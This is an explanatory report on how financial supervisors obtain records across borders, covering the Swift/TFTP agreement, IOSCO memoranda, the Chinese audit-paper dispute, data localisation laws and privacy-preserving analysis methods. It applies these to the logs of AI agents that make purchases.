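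The Treasury may search the messages only to fight terrorism, so the agreement would not help anyone investigate the extra $8,000 in the invented purchase. But it has run for 16 years, and the two sides have published figures on how often the Treasury searches and how often the overseers stop a search.

### From subpoenas to an agreement

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury set up the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program and began to subpoena Swift for records. Swift is based in Belgium, but until the end of 2009 it kept identical copies of its messages in Europe and the United States. The Treasury could therefore use a US subpoena to get the record of a payment from Amsterdam to Singapore that involved no American bank.

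The central banks that oversee Swift learned of the subpoenas in 2002 but considered them outside their role. The New York Times and other American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. In September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that Swift had broken data protection law, but it cleared the company two years later.

According to the European Commission's (2010) proposal for the agreement, Swift then opened a new centre in Switzerland and stopped storing a significant volume of its message data in the United States. After that, a US subpoena was no longer enough to obtain this data.

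EU governments signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the European Parliament the power to veto such agreements. Parliament rejected the text on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. Members objected to the transfer of data in bulk, to Europeans' weak rights in US courts and to the governments' haste. The revised text added a check by Europol, the EU's police agency, and an overseer appointed by the European Commission. Parliament approved it on 8 July by 484 votes to 109.

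### How a search works

The US Treasury collects Swift messages in bulk and then searches its own copy, under rules set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 July 2010 on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2010). If US analysts suspect that a European charity is sending money to a terrorist group, for example, the Treasury searches that copy instead of asking Swift for the charity's payments.

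1. **Request.** About once a month, the Treasury serves Swift with an order for certain types of message from certain regions. It must explain why it needs them and ask for as little as possible.
2. **Check.** The Treasury sends a copy of the order to Europol, which verifies that it meets the agreement's conditions. Europol doesn't see the messages themselves. Once it approves the order, Swift has to comply.
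3. **Transfer.** Swift sends the Treasury every message that fits the order and logs what it has sent. Most of these messages concern people whom nobody suspects.
4. **Search.** An analyst looks for the charity's name and enters the evidence that links it to terrorism. The system won't run a search without an entry for that link, and it logs the reason along with the search. The agreement forbids data mining and automated profiling.
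5. **Oversight.** Overseers appointed by Swift and the Commission can watch the search as it happens, ask for more evidence or block it. The Treasury does not pass on any results until they have finished.
6. **Deletion.** The Treasury must delete each message within five years of receiving it, unless a search has extracted it.

Swift transfers the data in bulk partly because its systems in 2010 were not designed to search the contents of messages for a named person. Bulk transfer also means the Treasury does not have to tell a private company whom it suspects.

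The Treasury may not request data on the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), the system through which people in Europe send each other euros. The agreement doesn't give a reason, but the exclusion keeps Europeans' wages, rents and other everyday payments out of a US database. European authorities can get those records from banks under their own laws. A dollar payment from the Netherlands to Germany is not a SEPA payment, so the Treasury could still receive data on it. The $48,000 payment to Singapore could also be in the database if the Treasury had requested that type of message from that region.

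The five-year deletion rule doesn't cover extracted messages, which the Treasury may keep for as long as an investigation or prosecution needs them. A message counts as extracted even if an analyst opened it for a few seconds and found it irrelevant, so it could stay in the database longer than a message nobody had opened. The EU team that last reviewed the agreement received no assurance that the Treasury ever deletes these irrelevant messages, although the Treasury was working on software that would apply the five-year rule to them again.

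### What the latest figures show

The most recent review appears to be the sixth, the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers December 2018 to November 2021.

| Activity over the three years | Number |
|---|---|
| US requests for data from Swift | 33 |
| Searches by US analysts | 29,807 |
| Searches that overseers queried | 697 |
| Searches that overseers blocked | 114 |
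| European requests for a search | 508 |
| Leads sent to Europe in reply | 47,845 |
| Further leads that the US sent without a request | 10,884 |

The overseers checked every search within one working day and blocked about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. That low rate could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient, and the figures can't show which.

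The review team also picked 20 searches at random and found that all of them complied, which is weak evidence by itself. If one search in 20 had broken the rules, or about 1,500 searches in all, a random sample of 20 would still contain no violations 36% of the time. The team had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the Treasury read the report before publication to identify classified material. This time the team also chose not to watch a demonstration of a search or visit the overseers' offices.

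The system of auditors seems to have worked at least once. In September 2020, the Treasury discovered that it had accidentally kept some data beyond the five-year limit while moving files to new storage. It told the auditors Swift employs to monitor the programme, and a week later they watched the Treasury delete the data. Analysts had not been able to search the surplus copy.

### Are the leads worth the intrusion?

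The Commission considers the programme a key tool against terrorism. According to EU Reporter's *EU-US co-operation on tackling terrorist financing continues to produce results*, leads from 2016 to 2018 helped investigations into terrorist attacks in Europe, including those in Stockholm, Barcelona and Turku. Investigators also used the programme after an attack in Vienna. A payment can connect an attacker to someone who appears nowhere else in the evidence, and bulk storage lets an analyst examine payments made years before the attacker became a suspect.

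The number of leads is a poor measure of this value. In the agreement's first three years, European authorities made 158 requests and received 924 leads, or about six per request. The fifth review reported about 175 per request and the sixth about 94. Terrorism cases are unlikely to have changed that much, so the number probably depends on how many payments each search turns up and how officials count them. About 40% of the latest European requests produced no results, though that can be informative, because it may mean a suspect has stopped using banks. The Treasury often isn't told whether its leads were useful, so nobody can calculate how many contributed to an arrest.

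The intrusion is just as hard to measure. The Treasury won't disclose how many messages it receives, arguing that terrorists could work out from the total which regions and message types to avoid. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether 29,807 searches justify the size of the collection. The safeguards limit what analysts look at, but critics object to the collection itself, which the overseers have no power to reduce.

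The Treasury reviews what it asks for. After its evaluation of 2019 and 2020, it recommended dropping three jurisdictions and two message types that had been of little use, and adding three jurisdictions to counter racially or ethnically motivated extremists.

Europol's check is meant to limit the collection of data, but Europol also benefits from the data and so has a reason to want the collection to continue. In the latest review period, it made 52 requests for searches itself, forwarded another 456 from EU countries and received almost half of the leads from all searches. In 2011, its data protection supervisor at the time found that Europol had approved US requests that were too vague to check properly, relying partly on information given orally.

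The paperwork has since improved, and Europol now takes two days on average to check a request. In the three years covered by the sixth review, it never needed to ask the Treasury for more information. The Commission argues that Europol, as a law enforcement agency, knows enough to assess the security grounds for a request. This knowledge is a good reason for Europol to advise on requests, but a weaker reason for it to decide on them.

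Individuals have little chance of correcting a mistake. A European can ask, through a national data protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but not whether it holds their data. Nobody made such a request in the latest review period, and by 2022 nobody had brought a claim for redress in the United States. The lack of complaints is not very reassuring, because people don't learn that an analyst has read their messages.

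### The dispute of 2013

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been intercepting Swift data outside the agreement. On 23 October, Parliament passed a resolution, by 280 votes to 254, calling for the EU to suspend the agreement. The resolution was non-binding (Maguire, 2013, *Suspend EU-US Bank Data Transfer Say MEPs, Response To NSA Snooping*). Greens/EFA's *NSA/SWIFT scandal* quotes Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Green member of Parliament, as saying that the revelations "make a mockery of the EU's agreement".

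The European Commission refused to suspend the agreement. According to Finextra's *EU to maintain bank data sharing deal with US government following assurances*, the Commission had received a written assurance that the United States had not breached the agreement and saw no need for further consultations. Members of the European Parliament asked for proof. The US Treasury repeated the assurance for the sixth review, but none of the agreement's safeguards could confirm it. The overseers see searches that analysts make inside the programme, but a secret interception would not appear in their logs.

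### Where the agreement stands

The agreement's first term ended in 2015, and it now renews every year unless one side gives notice. The European Commission's *ProtectEU* (2026), a counter-terrorism plan from February, describes the agreement as a continuing source of valuable leads. But the sixth review is four years old, and its figures end in 2021.

One outside check in the United States has also weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the programme in 2020 and judged it well designed, but recommended better written guidance for analysts. On 27 January 2025, the new administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members (García Hermida-Van Der Walle, 2025, *Consequences of the Trump administration for data protection and privacy*). Sorel, Pimpie and colleagues (2025) wrote in March, in *Suspension of US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board investigations*,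 that the board could no longer open investigations. The overseers appointed by Swift and the Commission do not depend on the board, so the dismissals did not remove their check on each search.

Europe has been considering its own system for searching the messages since the agreement began. In 2010, EU governments said they would consider whether to renew the agreement if no European system existed after five years. The European Commission (2011) wanted such a system to help fight terrorism in Europe and to send less personal data abroad, since European staff could search the messages and send only the results. One option gave Europol a central role. In a statement, Greens/EFA called the idea of Europol analysing all EU bank data in bulk "absurd".

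The European Commission (2013) then weighed the benefits against the cost and the effect on fundamental rights, and decided that the case for a European system had not been clearly made. According to *An EU Terrorist Finance Tracking System*, a paper from the London think tank RUSI, the Commission returned to the idea in a 2016 action plan but did not build the system.

The February 2026 plan provides for another study and sets a target of 2030. The new system would cover SEPA payments, crypto-assets and online payments, and would also help trace the proceeds of organised crime. Many companies hold those records, so building the system would involve some of the same difficulties as collecting the records of AI agents.

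### Applying the model to agent records

The overseers' power to block a search is the feature most worth copying, because it can prevent an improper disclosure that a review a year later could only punish. A similar rule for agent records could require a foreign supervisor to name the transaction it is investigating and give its reasons, and let an overseer appointed by the other country refuse the search. The Treasury's analysts made about 40 searches per working day, few enough for a small team to check. If supervisors used AI agents to make thousands a day, human overseers could examine only a sample.

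Someone other than the searcher should also keep the log of searches. EU rules on police access to national bank account registers provide a useful list of what to record: the case reference, the date and time, the type of data used in the search, an identifier for the results, the authority and the official. But the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Directive (EU) 2019/1153* (2026) found two cases in which the authorities that made the searches kept the logs themselves, so police who misused a register could alter the evidence.

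An advance check like Europol's would be more credible if the body doing it received none of the data. A data protection authority could decide on requests after consulting people who understand agents' logs.

The bulk transfer would be much harder to copy because it depends on Swift, where a single order can cover payments between thousands of banks, all in standard formats that an analyst can search by name. Seven organisations hold the records of the invented purchase, and much of what the agents agreed is in free text. The nearest equivalent to Swift would be a large model host, which may process messages for thousands of companies. Copying those messages would reveal far more than names and payments, including price negotiations, business plans and people's health problems.

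The safeguards also depend on the programme's narrow purpose. An overseer can check whether there is evidence linking a charity to terrorism, but if the permitted purpose were "supervising AI agents", almost any search would qualify. An agreement on AI agents would therefore need a separate test for each kind of suspected wrongdoing. The ban on data mining would also prevent a supervisor from looking for sales agents at rival companies that kept raising their prices together, because the Swift rules allow a search only when there is already a suspect.

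Governments also could not simply extend the existing agreement to agents' logs, because it covers only payment messages and related data, and its preamble rules out treating it as a precedent for sharing any other form of data.

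## Requests between supervisors and the laws that limit them

Most supervisors have to ask a counterpart abroad for each record they need, whereas the US Treasury can search its own copy of Swift's messages. Securities regulators make thousands of such requests a year under a memorandum from 2002. The memorandum works best when the regulator can already name a suspect and a bank or broker has the records. An AI agent's log is harder to obtain, because a model host that no financial supervisor oversees may hold the log and delete it before the request arrives. Many countries also forbid companies to send certain records directly to a foreign authority.

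### What securities regulators promise each other

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is the worldwide association of securities regulators. Under IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002), one regulator can ask another for records "sufficient to reconstruct all securities and derivatives transactions", including records of the bank accounts the money passed through. The *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) adds to the records a regulator can request.

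| Type of help | 2002 memorandum | Enhanced memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Trading records | Completed transactions | Also orders that never traded |
| Auditors' working papers | Not mentioned | Included |
| Witnesses | Statements, under oath where the law allows | Also compelled attendance in person |
| Assets | Not mentioned | Freezing them where the law allows |
| Phone and internet records | Not mentioned | Who used a service and when, but not what they said |
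| Recorded calls and messages | Not mentioned | Only from firms the regulator supervises |

A request must describe the facts, explain why the records would help and name the laws that someone may have broken. The requesting regulator may use the material it receives for the purpose of the request or a closely related one, such as prosecuting the same conduct, and needs consent for anything else. It must also keep the material confidential. If a court orders it to disclose the material, it must first warn the other regulator and raise any legal objection it can.

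A regulator can refuse a request that would make it break its own country's law, that overlaps with a criminal case there against the same people over the same facts, or that would harm the public or national interest. It can't refuse merely because the conduct is legal in its own country. This rule would help in cases involving AI agents, since one country may ban a trading tactic that another has not yet considered.

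Neither memorandum is legally binding, but the test for signing gives them some force. Each applicant submits its laws, and a team from other regulators checks that the applicant has the power to collect and share the records despite any secrecy rules. A regulator can't become a full member of IOSCO without signing, so one that lacks these powers has a reason to ask its legislature for them.

IOSCO (2022) counted 129 signatories to the original memorandum, up from eight in its first year. Requests rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021, about 43 per signatory. The enhanced version has spread more slowly. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain signed it in May 2025, joining 27 others, according to The Asset.

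### Half a minute of trading in Tokyo

On 25 September 2013, Areion Asset Management, a hedge fund manager in Hong Kong, bought 7.9 million shares in the Japanese manufacturer Nitto Denko in the 30 seconds before the Tokyo market closed. The purchases pushed up the price, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Watchdog Recommends Fine for Hong Kong Hedge Fund*.

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) learned of the trades in April 2014, when another licensed firm reported its client, a fund that Areion managed. Clifford Chance's *Hong Kong court clarifies individuals right against self-incrimination under section 181* (2019) describes this report as the start of the case. The SFC ordered Areion to hand over trading information and then told Japan's Financial Services Agency about the suspicion, according to the legal note *Can you remain silent upon receiving a section 181 notice*.

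Japan's regulators asked the SFC for help in July 2014, and it agreed the same month, according to a case summary published by NYU. The SFC sent them material in several batches (Mayer Brown, 2019). NYU's *Hong Kong Court Confirms the SFC's Broad Powers to Share Investigation Materials* lists the conditions under which Hong Kong law allowed this. The foreign regulator must do a similar job and be bound by adequate secrecy rules, and the help must either benefit investors or assist the foreign regulator without harming the public interest.

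The Japanese regulators also observed the SFC's interview with Areion's majority shareholder, who consented to their presence but claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. The regulators had agreed to use the SFC's information only for administrative or regulatory purposes, not in a criminal case (Conventus Law, 2019). On 5 December 2014, a few days after the interview, the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission's *Recommendation for Administrative Monetary Penalty Payment Order for Market Manipulation* (2014) called for a fine, which the Financial Services Agency later imposed.

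The request produced a result in about five months, and the recommendation came a little over 14 months after the trade. Areion and its shareholder went to court in Hong Kong to challenge the SFC's handover of the material. The court dismissed the case in February 2019 (SFC, 2019), more than four years after the recommendation.

Japan made its request at least nine months after the trade. If an AI agent had placed the orders and its owner had kept the log for only six months, as one of the draft log formats suggests for most systems, the log would have been gone by then.

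### Known suspects and unknown patterns

Japan's regulators knew whom to ask about because a firm in Hong Kong had reported its client. Suppose instead a regulator sees the share prices of six small companies jump together every few days and suspects that trading agents in several countries are reacting to one another. It doesn't know who runs the agents, so it can't say which records it needs. A request for every agent's log from every broker in Singapore would probably fail, because the regulator couldn't explain why any particular log would help.

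Even when a supervisor has a suspect, requests are slow if the task has passed through several countries. A first reply from Singapore might show that the important instruction came from an agent in India, which would require a second request. At five months each, three requests in a row would take 15 months. The enhanced memorandum requires an acknowledgement within seven working days but sets no deadline for providing the records.

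Both memoranda call for regulators to volunteer useful information, as the SFC did. This can help identify an unknown suspect, but only if a regulator notices something odd in its own country. If agents in six countries each make trades that look innocent on their own, no regulator has a reason to send a tip.

Some agreements cover routine supervision, so requests under them don't depend on a suspected offence. Securities Commission Malaysia joined one for the Asia-Pacific region in October 2022, according to its *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*. To detect patterns, supervisors may do better with standing access to shared data, such as derivatives reports, or with joint analysis that leaves the records where they are.

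### When a model host has the log

Suppose a Hong Kong fund's trading agent runs on a model hosted in the United States, and the SFC wants to see what instructions the agent received. The memoranda allow the SFC to ask for records from any person, not just a financial firm. In principle, the SEC could subpoena the host for them.

The contents of messages are harder to obtain. The enhanced memorandum's provision on internet providers covers the customer's name, payment details and session times. These records could show that the agent was running at 10:00, but not what anyone had told it. The memorandum's provision on recorded communications applies only to firms that the regulator supervises. In practice, US email providers insist on a warrant before they release the contents of a customer's messages, and the SEC can't apply for one because it brings only civil cases. The law is unsettled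 on whether the same protection covers exchanges with a model host.

The SFC could instead order the fund to fetch its own exchanges from the host. That avoids the question of whether the SEC needs a warrant, but it alerts the fund and works only while the host still has the data.

Banks' suppliers are easier for supervisors to reach. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required a bank's contract for an important outsourced technology service to let the bank's supervisor inspect and audit the supplier. European supervisors can also directly oversee cloud companies they consider critical to finance. They check that the service is secure and reliable, but this role gives them no general right to read the messages of a cloud company's other customers. A manufacturer that rents a model does not have to provide for supervisor access in its contract.

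The invented purchase would fall outside both memoranda because machine parts are not securities. The memoranda could apply if the manufacturer's shares were listed and it had staged the purchase to mislead investors. A tax authority would need a tax treaty instead, and a central bank would need its own agreement with the foreign bank supervisor.

### Laws that keep records at home

**Personal data.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending information about identifiable people outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. According to *EDPB Issues First Opinion on Administrative Arrangements Under the GDPR* (Ronco and Farmer, 2019), the starting point is that the European Commission must have found that the other country protects data adequately, which it has done for only a few countries. Otherwise, the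 sender needs safeguards, such as an agreement between public authorities, or must rely on one of a few narrow exceptions, such as important reasons of public interest.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, EU courts and authorities can recognise a foreign court's or agency's demand for personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, though the company may have another lawful ground for transferring the data. In the invented purchase, the purchasing manager's name is personal data, but the price of the parts is not. A Dutch authority could therefore often send the commercial records first and settle the legal basis for sending the names later.

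Securities regulators have had a common administrative arrangement for transferring data since 2019. IOSCO and ESMA submitted it to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents Europe's data protection authorities. The EDPB considered it under the GDPR article on agreements between public authorities, and ESMA welcomed the board's opinion in *EU and global securities regulators welcome agreement on data transfer* (2019).

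The arrangement lists the EEA authorities that may send personal data, the foreign authorities that may receive it, and the safeguards they must apply. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Notice of Administrative Arrangement for the Transfer of Personal Data* (2019) says that signing lets the Canadian regulator keep receiving such information. Transfers can also be suspended, and the EDPS (2019), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, approved ESMA's use of the arrangement on condition that ESMA report any suspension without undue delay. The arrangement does not cover companies, so the Dutch manufacturer could not use it to send an agent's log to a foreign regulator.

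Under the bank secrecy rules in Singapore's Banking Act, a bank commits a crime if it reveals customer information except in listed circumstances, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to three years. If De Nederlandsche Bank wrote directly to the supplier's bank, the bank would risk breaking the law by answering, so the Dutch authority would have to go through the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Swiss law makes it a crime to collect evidence for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission, which limits what a foreign official can do there in person.

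**Data localisation** laws dictate where a company must store its data. Since 2018 the Reserve Bank of India has required companies that run payment systems to store their payment data only in India, although a copy of the Indian part of a cross-border payment may also be kept abroad. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new customers in India because the company had not complied, and it lifted the ban 11 months later. A localisation rule means that a foreign supervisor can't get the records from a copy elsewhere, but it does not always stop the authorities from sharing them.

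**Blocking laws.** China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. China's Securities Law also bars foreign securities regulators from gathering evidence in China directly. If the supplier in the invented purchase were in Shenzhen, it would need approval to send its sales agent's log to Dutch prosecutors, even to clear its own name.

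France has had a similar law since 1968. It bans sending commercial or financial documents abroad as evidence for foreign proceedings unless a treaty or other agreement allows it. US courts sometimes order companies to produce the documents anyway, which forces them to break one country's law or the other's.

The secrecy and blocking laws all stop a company from giving information directly to a foreign authority, but they usually allow the information to go through the company's own government. That government can then decide what to send and how fast.

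### What criminal investigators can demand

Prosecutors have faster ways to get data from abroad, but supervisors can't simply use them. In 2013 US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to comply with a valid US order for data they control, wherever they store it. The Act also allows agreements that let foreign investigators send orders directly to US companies when investigating serious crimes. The UK's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024.

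The EU's e-evidence rules began to apply on 18 August 2026. They let a judge in one participating EU country send an order directly to a service provider in another. For some data, a prosecutor can also do this.

| | IOSCO memoranda | CLOUD Act | EU e-evidence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who asks** | A securities regulator, through its foreign counterpart | US investigators, or those of a country with an agreement | A judge or prosecutor in an EU country |
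| **Who must answer** | Anyone the counterpart has the power to compel | Communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction | Communications, storage and similar services in the EU, but not financial services |
| **Location of the data** | Normally the counterpart's country | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| **Deadline** | None for the records | Depends on the order | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency |

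The e-evidence rules generally allow an order for the contents of messages only if the suspected crime carries a maximum sentence of at least three years or is one of certain listed offences. If the $48,000 payment was made with a stolen signing key, the theft would probably qualify, but a manager's unrecorded decision to raise the agent's limit would not, because it isn't a crime. An investigator may not know which explanation is true until they have read the logs.

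The EU rules also let investigators order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension, while they prepare the full request. Neither IOSCO memorandum has a specific procedure for this. Of the tools for criminal investigations, the preservation order may be the most useful one to copy for agents' logs.

A supervisor who suspects a crime can pass the case to prosecutors, but that may change how everyone can use the evidence. In the Areion case, Hong Kong sent material to Japan under an agreement that ruled out its use in criminal cases.

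### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

An auditor's working papers record what the auditor checked before approving a company's accounts. Like an agent's log, they show the steps that led to a result, and investigators need them if the result turns out to be false. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. More than 50 jurisdictions let its inspectors in. China refused to admit them for more than a decade, according to Orrick (2022).

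China said it could provide the papers only under a cooperation agreement. PCAOB (2021) complained that Chinese authorities kept taking positions that stopped such agreements from being completed or fully carried out.

Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020, after the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which was listed in New York, disclosed that it had invented sales. The act would ban US trading in a company's shares if China blocked inspection of its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021, the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its inspections. At the time, 15 audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong were signing the accounts of 191 companies, worth a combined $1.9 trillion.

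China began helping with the PCAOB's document requests in April 2022 and signed a protocol on 26 August. The PCAOB set three tests for the protocol (PCAOB, 2022). Inspectors had to be able to choose firms and audits without consulting China, see complete papers and keep what they needed, and interview everyone involved in an audit.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, examining eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They chose these from audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They asked for documents in two batches, halfway through the visit and at the end, and received both on time. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that access was blocked. Two weeks later, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

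After gaining access, inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, according to the first inspection reports in May 2023. PCAOB's *All International Updates* records that the board fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million in November 2023.

China kept some control. Its securities regulator said when announcing the protocol that the Americans would get the papers through the Chinese authorities, which would also take part in interviews. The PCAOB's account of the test is consistent with this, describing Chinese officials transferring the documents and arranging for witnesses to appear. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure suggests that the threat may have led some companies to give up their listing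 rather than accept future inspections.

The agreement still holds, but US officials have questioned whether China fully complies. In February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told the Senate that new PCAOB members would examine how robust the access is (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met China's securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB. According to the article, the US side insists that it is not lowering its standards and that continued full access is essential.

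The timing is good evidence that the threat of delisting worked. Years of negotiation had achieved little, but China signed 20 months after the law passed. However, the United States had a market that Chinese companies badly wanted access to, and the PCAOB had to inspect only a small number of firms, which had registered with it voluntarily. It could also test whether China was honoring the agreement. The Netherlands or Singapore would have less leverage if they threatened to shut out foreign companies to obtain agents' logs. The EU might have enough if it made access to its market conditional on keeping and producing the logs. Like a delisting, a ban would also cause harm at home, in this case to companies that rely on foreign suppliers.

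### Payment data and the Financial Stability Board

Governments have also tried to narrow the differences between national data rules. The Financial Stability Board opened a consultation on data rules for cross-border payments in July 2024 and published its final recommendations on 12 December, according to riskcompliance.biz. It wants countries to align the information that payments must carry, promote common identifiers such as the LEI, and ease restrictions on moving payment data while protecting privacy.

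One country may require a bank to check a payer's name against a sanctions list while another country's privacy or localisation law stops the bank from receiving the name. The board's recommendations would help with that conflict. They would help less with agents' logs, because the recommendations concern payment data and not the instructions or negotiations that led to the payment.

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) set up a Forum on Cross-Border Payments Data, which brings together experts in payments, money laundering, sanctions and privacy (BankersOnline, *FSB establishes forum on cross-border payments data*). These experts often answer to different ministries, and a country's own rules may conflict with one another because nobody has compared them.

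So far, the clearest progress has been in organisation. CIJ Europe's *G20 Cross-Border Payments Roadmap*, which covers the board's 2025 progress report, says the technical foundations are largely in place but countries still have to put the policies into practice. The board's chair, Andrew Bailey, has announced a review for 2027, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Chair Calls for Cross-Border Payment Reforms*. The review can expose delays, but it can't end them because the recommendations aren't binding.

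### Local control or foreign access?

Countries have good reasons to want control over records. A Dutch employee whose messages appear in an agent's log can go to a Dutch court if a Dutch authority misuses them, but would struggle to bring a case in Singapore or New York. Logs may also reveal trade secrets, and a foreign government might use them to enforce sanctions that the employee's own country rejects. The early Swift subpoenas showed that storing data abroad can give a foreign government access to it without the consent of the country it came from.

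Local storage can also help supervisors. The Reserve Bank of India justified its local storage rule by citing the need for "unfettered supervisory access" to payment data. If the only copy of a log is on an American server, Indian authorities may have to ask the United States for records of a payment between two Indians.

Supervisors who need access from abroad reply that wrongdoers can choose where to keep their records. A thief who copied the purchasing agent's key might run the stolen agent from whichever country's authorities answer requests most slowly. Those authorities may also have little reason to hurry if all the victims are foreign, and they may not want to embarrass a large local employer. Localisation can also weaken supervision, because a bank that can't combine its records from several countries may miss a suspicious pattern across them.

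The two positions conflict more over who decides on access than over storage. A country can require companies to keep logs at home and still send them abroad when a supervisor gives a good reason. The home authority could decide whether the reason is good enough, as long as it had a deadline and had to explain a refusal. The enhanced memorandum already requires an explanation, and its seven-day acknowledgement could come with an order to preserve the records. Without such an order, the log could easily be deleted before a dispute over access is settled, and preserving it would not reveal anything to the foreign supervisor.

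## Analysing records without moving them across borders

Supervisors can find some cross-border patterns without moving raw records out of the country that holds them. Suppose regulators in the Netherlands and Singapore each suspect several companies of staging purchases between AI agents to move money. Neither wants to send its list abroad, but both want to know whether any company appears on both lists. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) reports that privacy limits on large-scale matching often prevent such comparisons. Cryptography can reveal the overlap and little else. Related methods let banks train a fraud model together, check spending against a shared limit, or prove that a payment passed a check.

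The BIS tested such methods in Projects Aurora and Mandala, and a simpler arrangement in Project Hertha. The detection rates from Aurora and Hertha are encouraging, but they come from tests on artificial payment data, and none of the three projects examined AI agents' logs.

### Matching protected identifiers

The regulators could find the overlap between the two lists by hashing each company's LEI and exchanging the hashes, because the same LEI always gives the same hash. But the Singapore regulator could also uncover the rest of the Dutch list. GLEIF publishes every LEI, more than 2.5 million of them, and a laptop can compute over a million SHA-256 hashes a second. The regulator could hash the whole database in a few seconds and look up each Dutch hash in the results.

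Short codes that nobody publishes, such as Social Security numbers, are just as easy to guess. Mixing a shared secret into each hash would stop outsiders, but both regulators would know the secret and could still try every value.

Private set intersection avoids this by giving each regulator its own secret. In this toy version, a public rule turns each LEI into a number from 1 to 22. Each regulator raises that number to its secret power, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. The Dutch regulator's secret power is 3 and the Singapore regulator's is 5.

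| Company | On whose list | Number | After that regulator's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Netherlands | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| B | Netherlands | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| A | Singapore | 5 | 20 | 19 |
| C | Singapore | 7 | 17 | 14 |

For company A, the Dutch regulator calculates 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, divides by 23, and sends the remainder, 10, to Singapore. The Singapore regulator raises 10 to the fifth power, divides by 23 again, and gets a remainder of 19. Starting in Singapore gives 20 and then the same 19, because the order of the secrets makes no difference. Company A therefore matches, and B and C don't. Neither regulator can test guesses about the other's list without the other's secret. Anyone could find secrets this small by trial and error, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

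Matching names instead of codes can produce false matches. Two lists of 10,000 names form 100 million pairs. If one pair in a million consists of different people with the same name, the regulators get 100 false matches. Spelling differences also hide true matches. LEIs avoid both problems, but many businesses don't have one.

### Training one model on data that stay put

In federated learning, each bank trains its own copy of a model and sends only the changes in the model's settings to a central server. Suppose one setting controls how strongly the model flags payments just below an agent's limit, and it starts at 0.5. Training on 3,000 payments moves a Dutch bank's copy to 0.8, while training on 1,000 payments moves a Singapore bank's copy to 0.4. The server gives the Dutch result three times the weight, so the average is 0.7, and both banks start the next round from that value.

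The Singapore bank benefits from the Dutch payments without seeing them. But each bank still applies the model only to its own records, so if money passes through accounts at both, the model may flag each account without anyone seeing the connection. The changes in the settings can also reveal data. If the Singapore bank had trained on a single payment, someone could infer a lot about that payment from the bank's changes.

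### Computing on split or encrypted data

Two banks can enforce an agent's monthly budget without telling each other the amounts, using a method that the BIS tested in Project Mandala for limits on capital flows. For example, if the budget is $40,000, Bank A has already paid $30,000 and Bank B receives a request for another $30,000, the banks can detect that the second payment would exceed the budget.

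1. Bank A picks a random number, 71,500, adds it to the 30,000 already spent and sends Bank B the total, 101,500.
2. Bank B adds the new 30,000, which makes 131,500.
3. Bank A adds its random number to the limit of 40,000, which makes 111,500.
4. The banks compare the totals. Bank B's is larger, so the payment would break the budget.

In the last step, the banks use a secure protocol that works through the totals' binary digits and reveals only which total is larger. If they showed each other the totals, Bank A could subtract 71,500 and 30,000 from Bank B's figure and learn the size of the request.

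Homomorphic encryption is another form of joint computation. It lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and only someone with the key can read the answer. But the encrypted data take up much more space, and the calculations take longer.

### Proving a fact about a hidden record

A supplier may want proof that an agent can spend at least $30,000. The manufacturer would rather not reveal the true limit of $40,000, because the supplier might raise its price to match. A chain of hashes can prove the fact without revealing the limit:

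1. A manager starts with a random secret, hashes it 40 times, once for each $1,000 of the limit, and signs the final hash. The agent receives the secret.
2. To prove that it can spend $30,000, the agent hashes the secret ten times and sends the result to the supplier.
3. The supplier hashes that result 30 more times. If this produces the signed hash, the limit is at least $30,000.

The supplier can't tell how many hashes came before the value it received. The agent couldn't prove a limit of $48,000, because it would need a value 48 hashes before the signed one and the chain has only 40.

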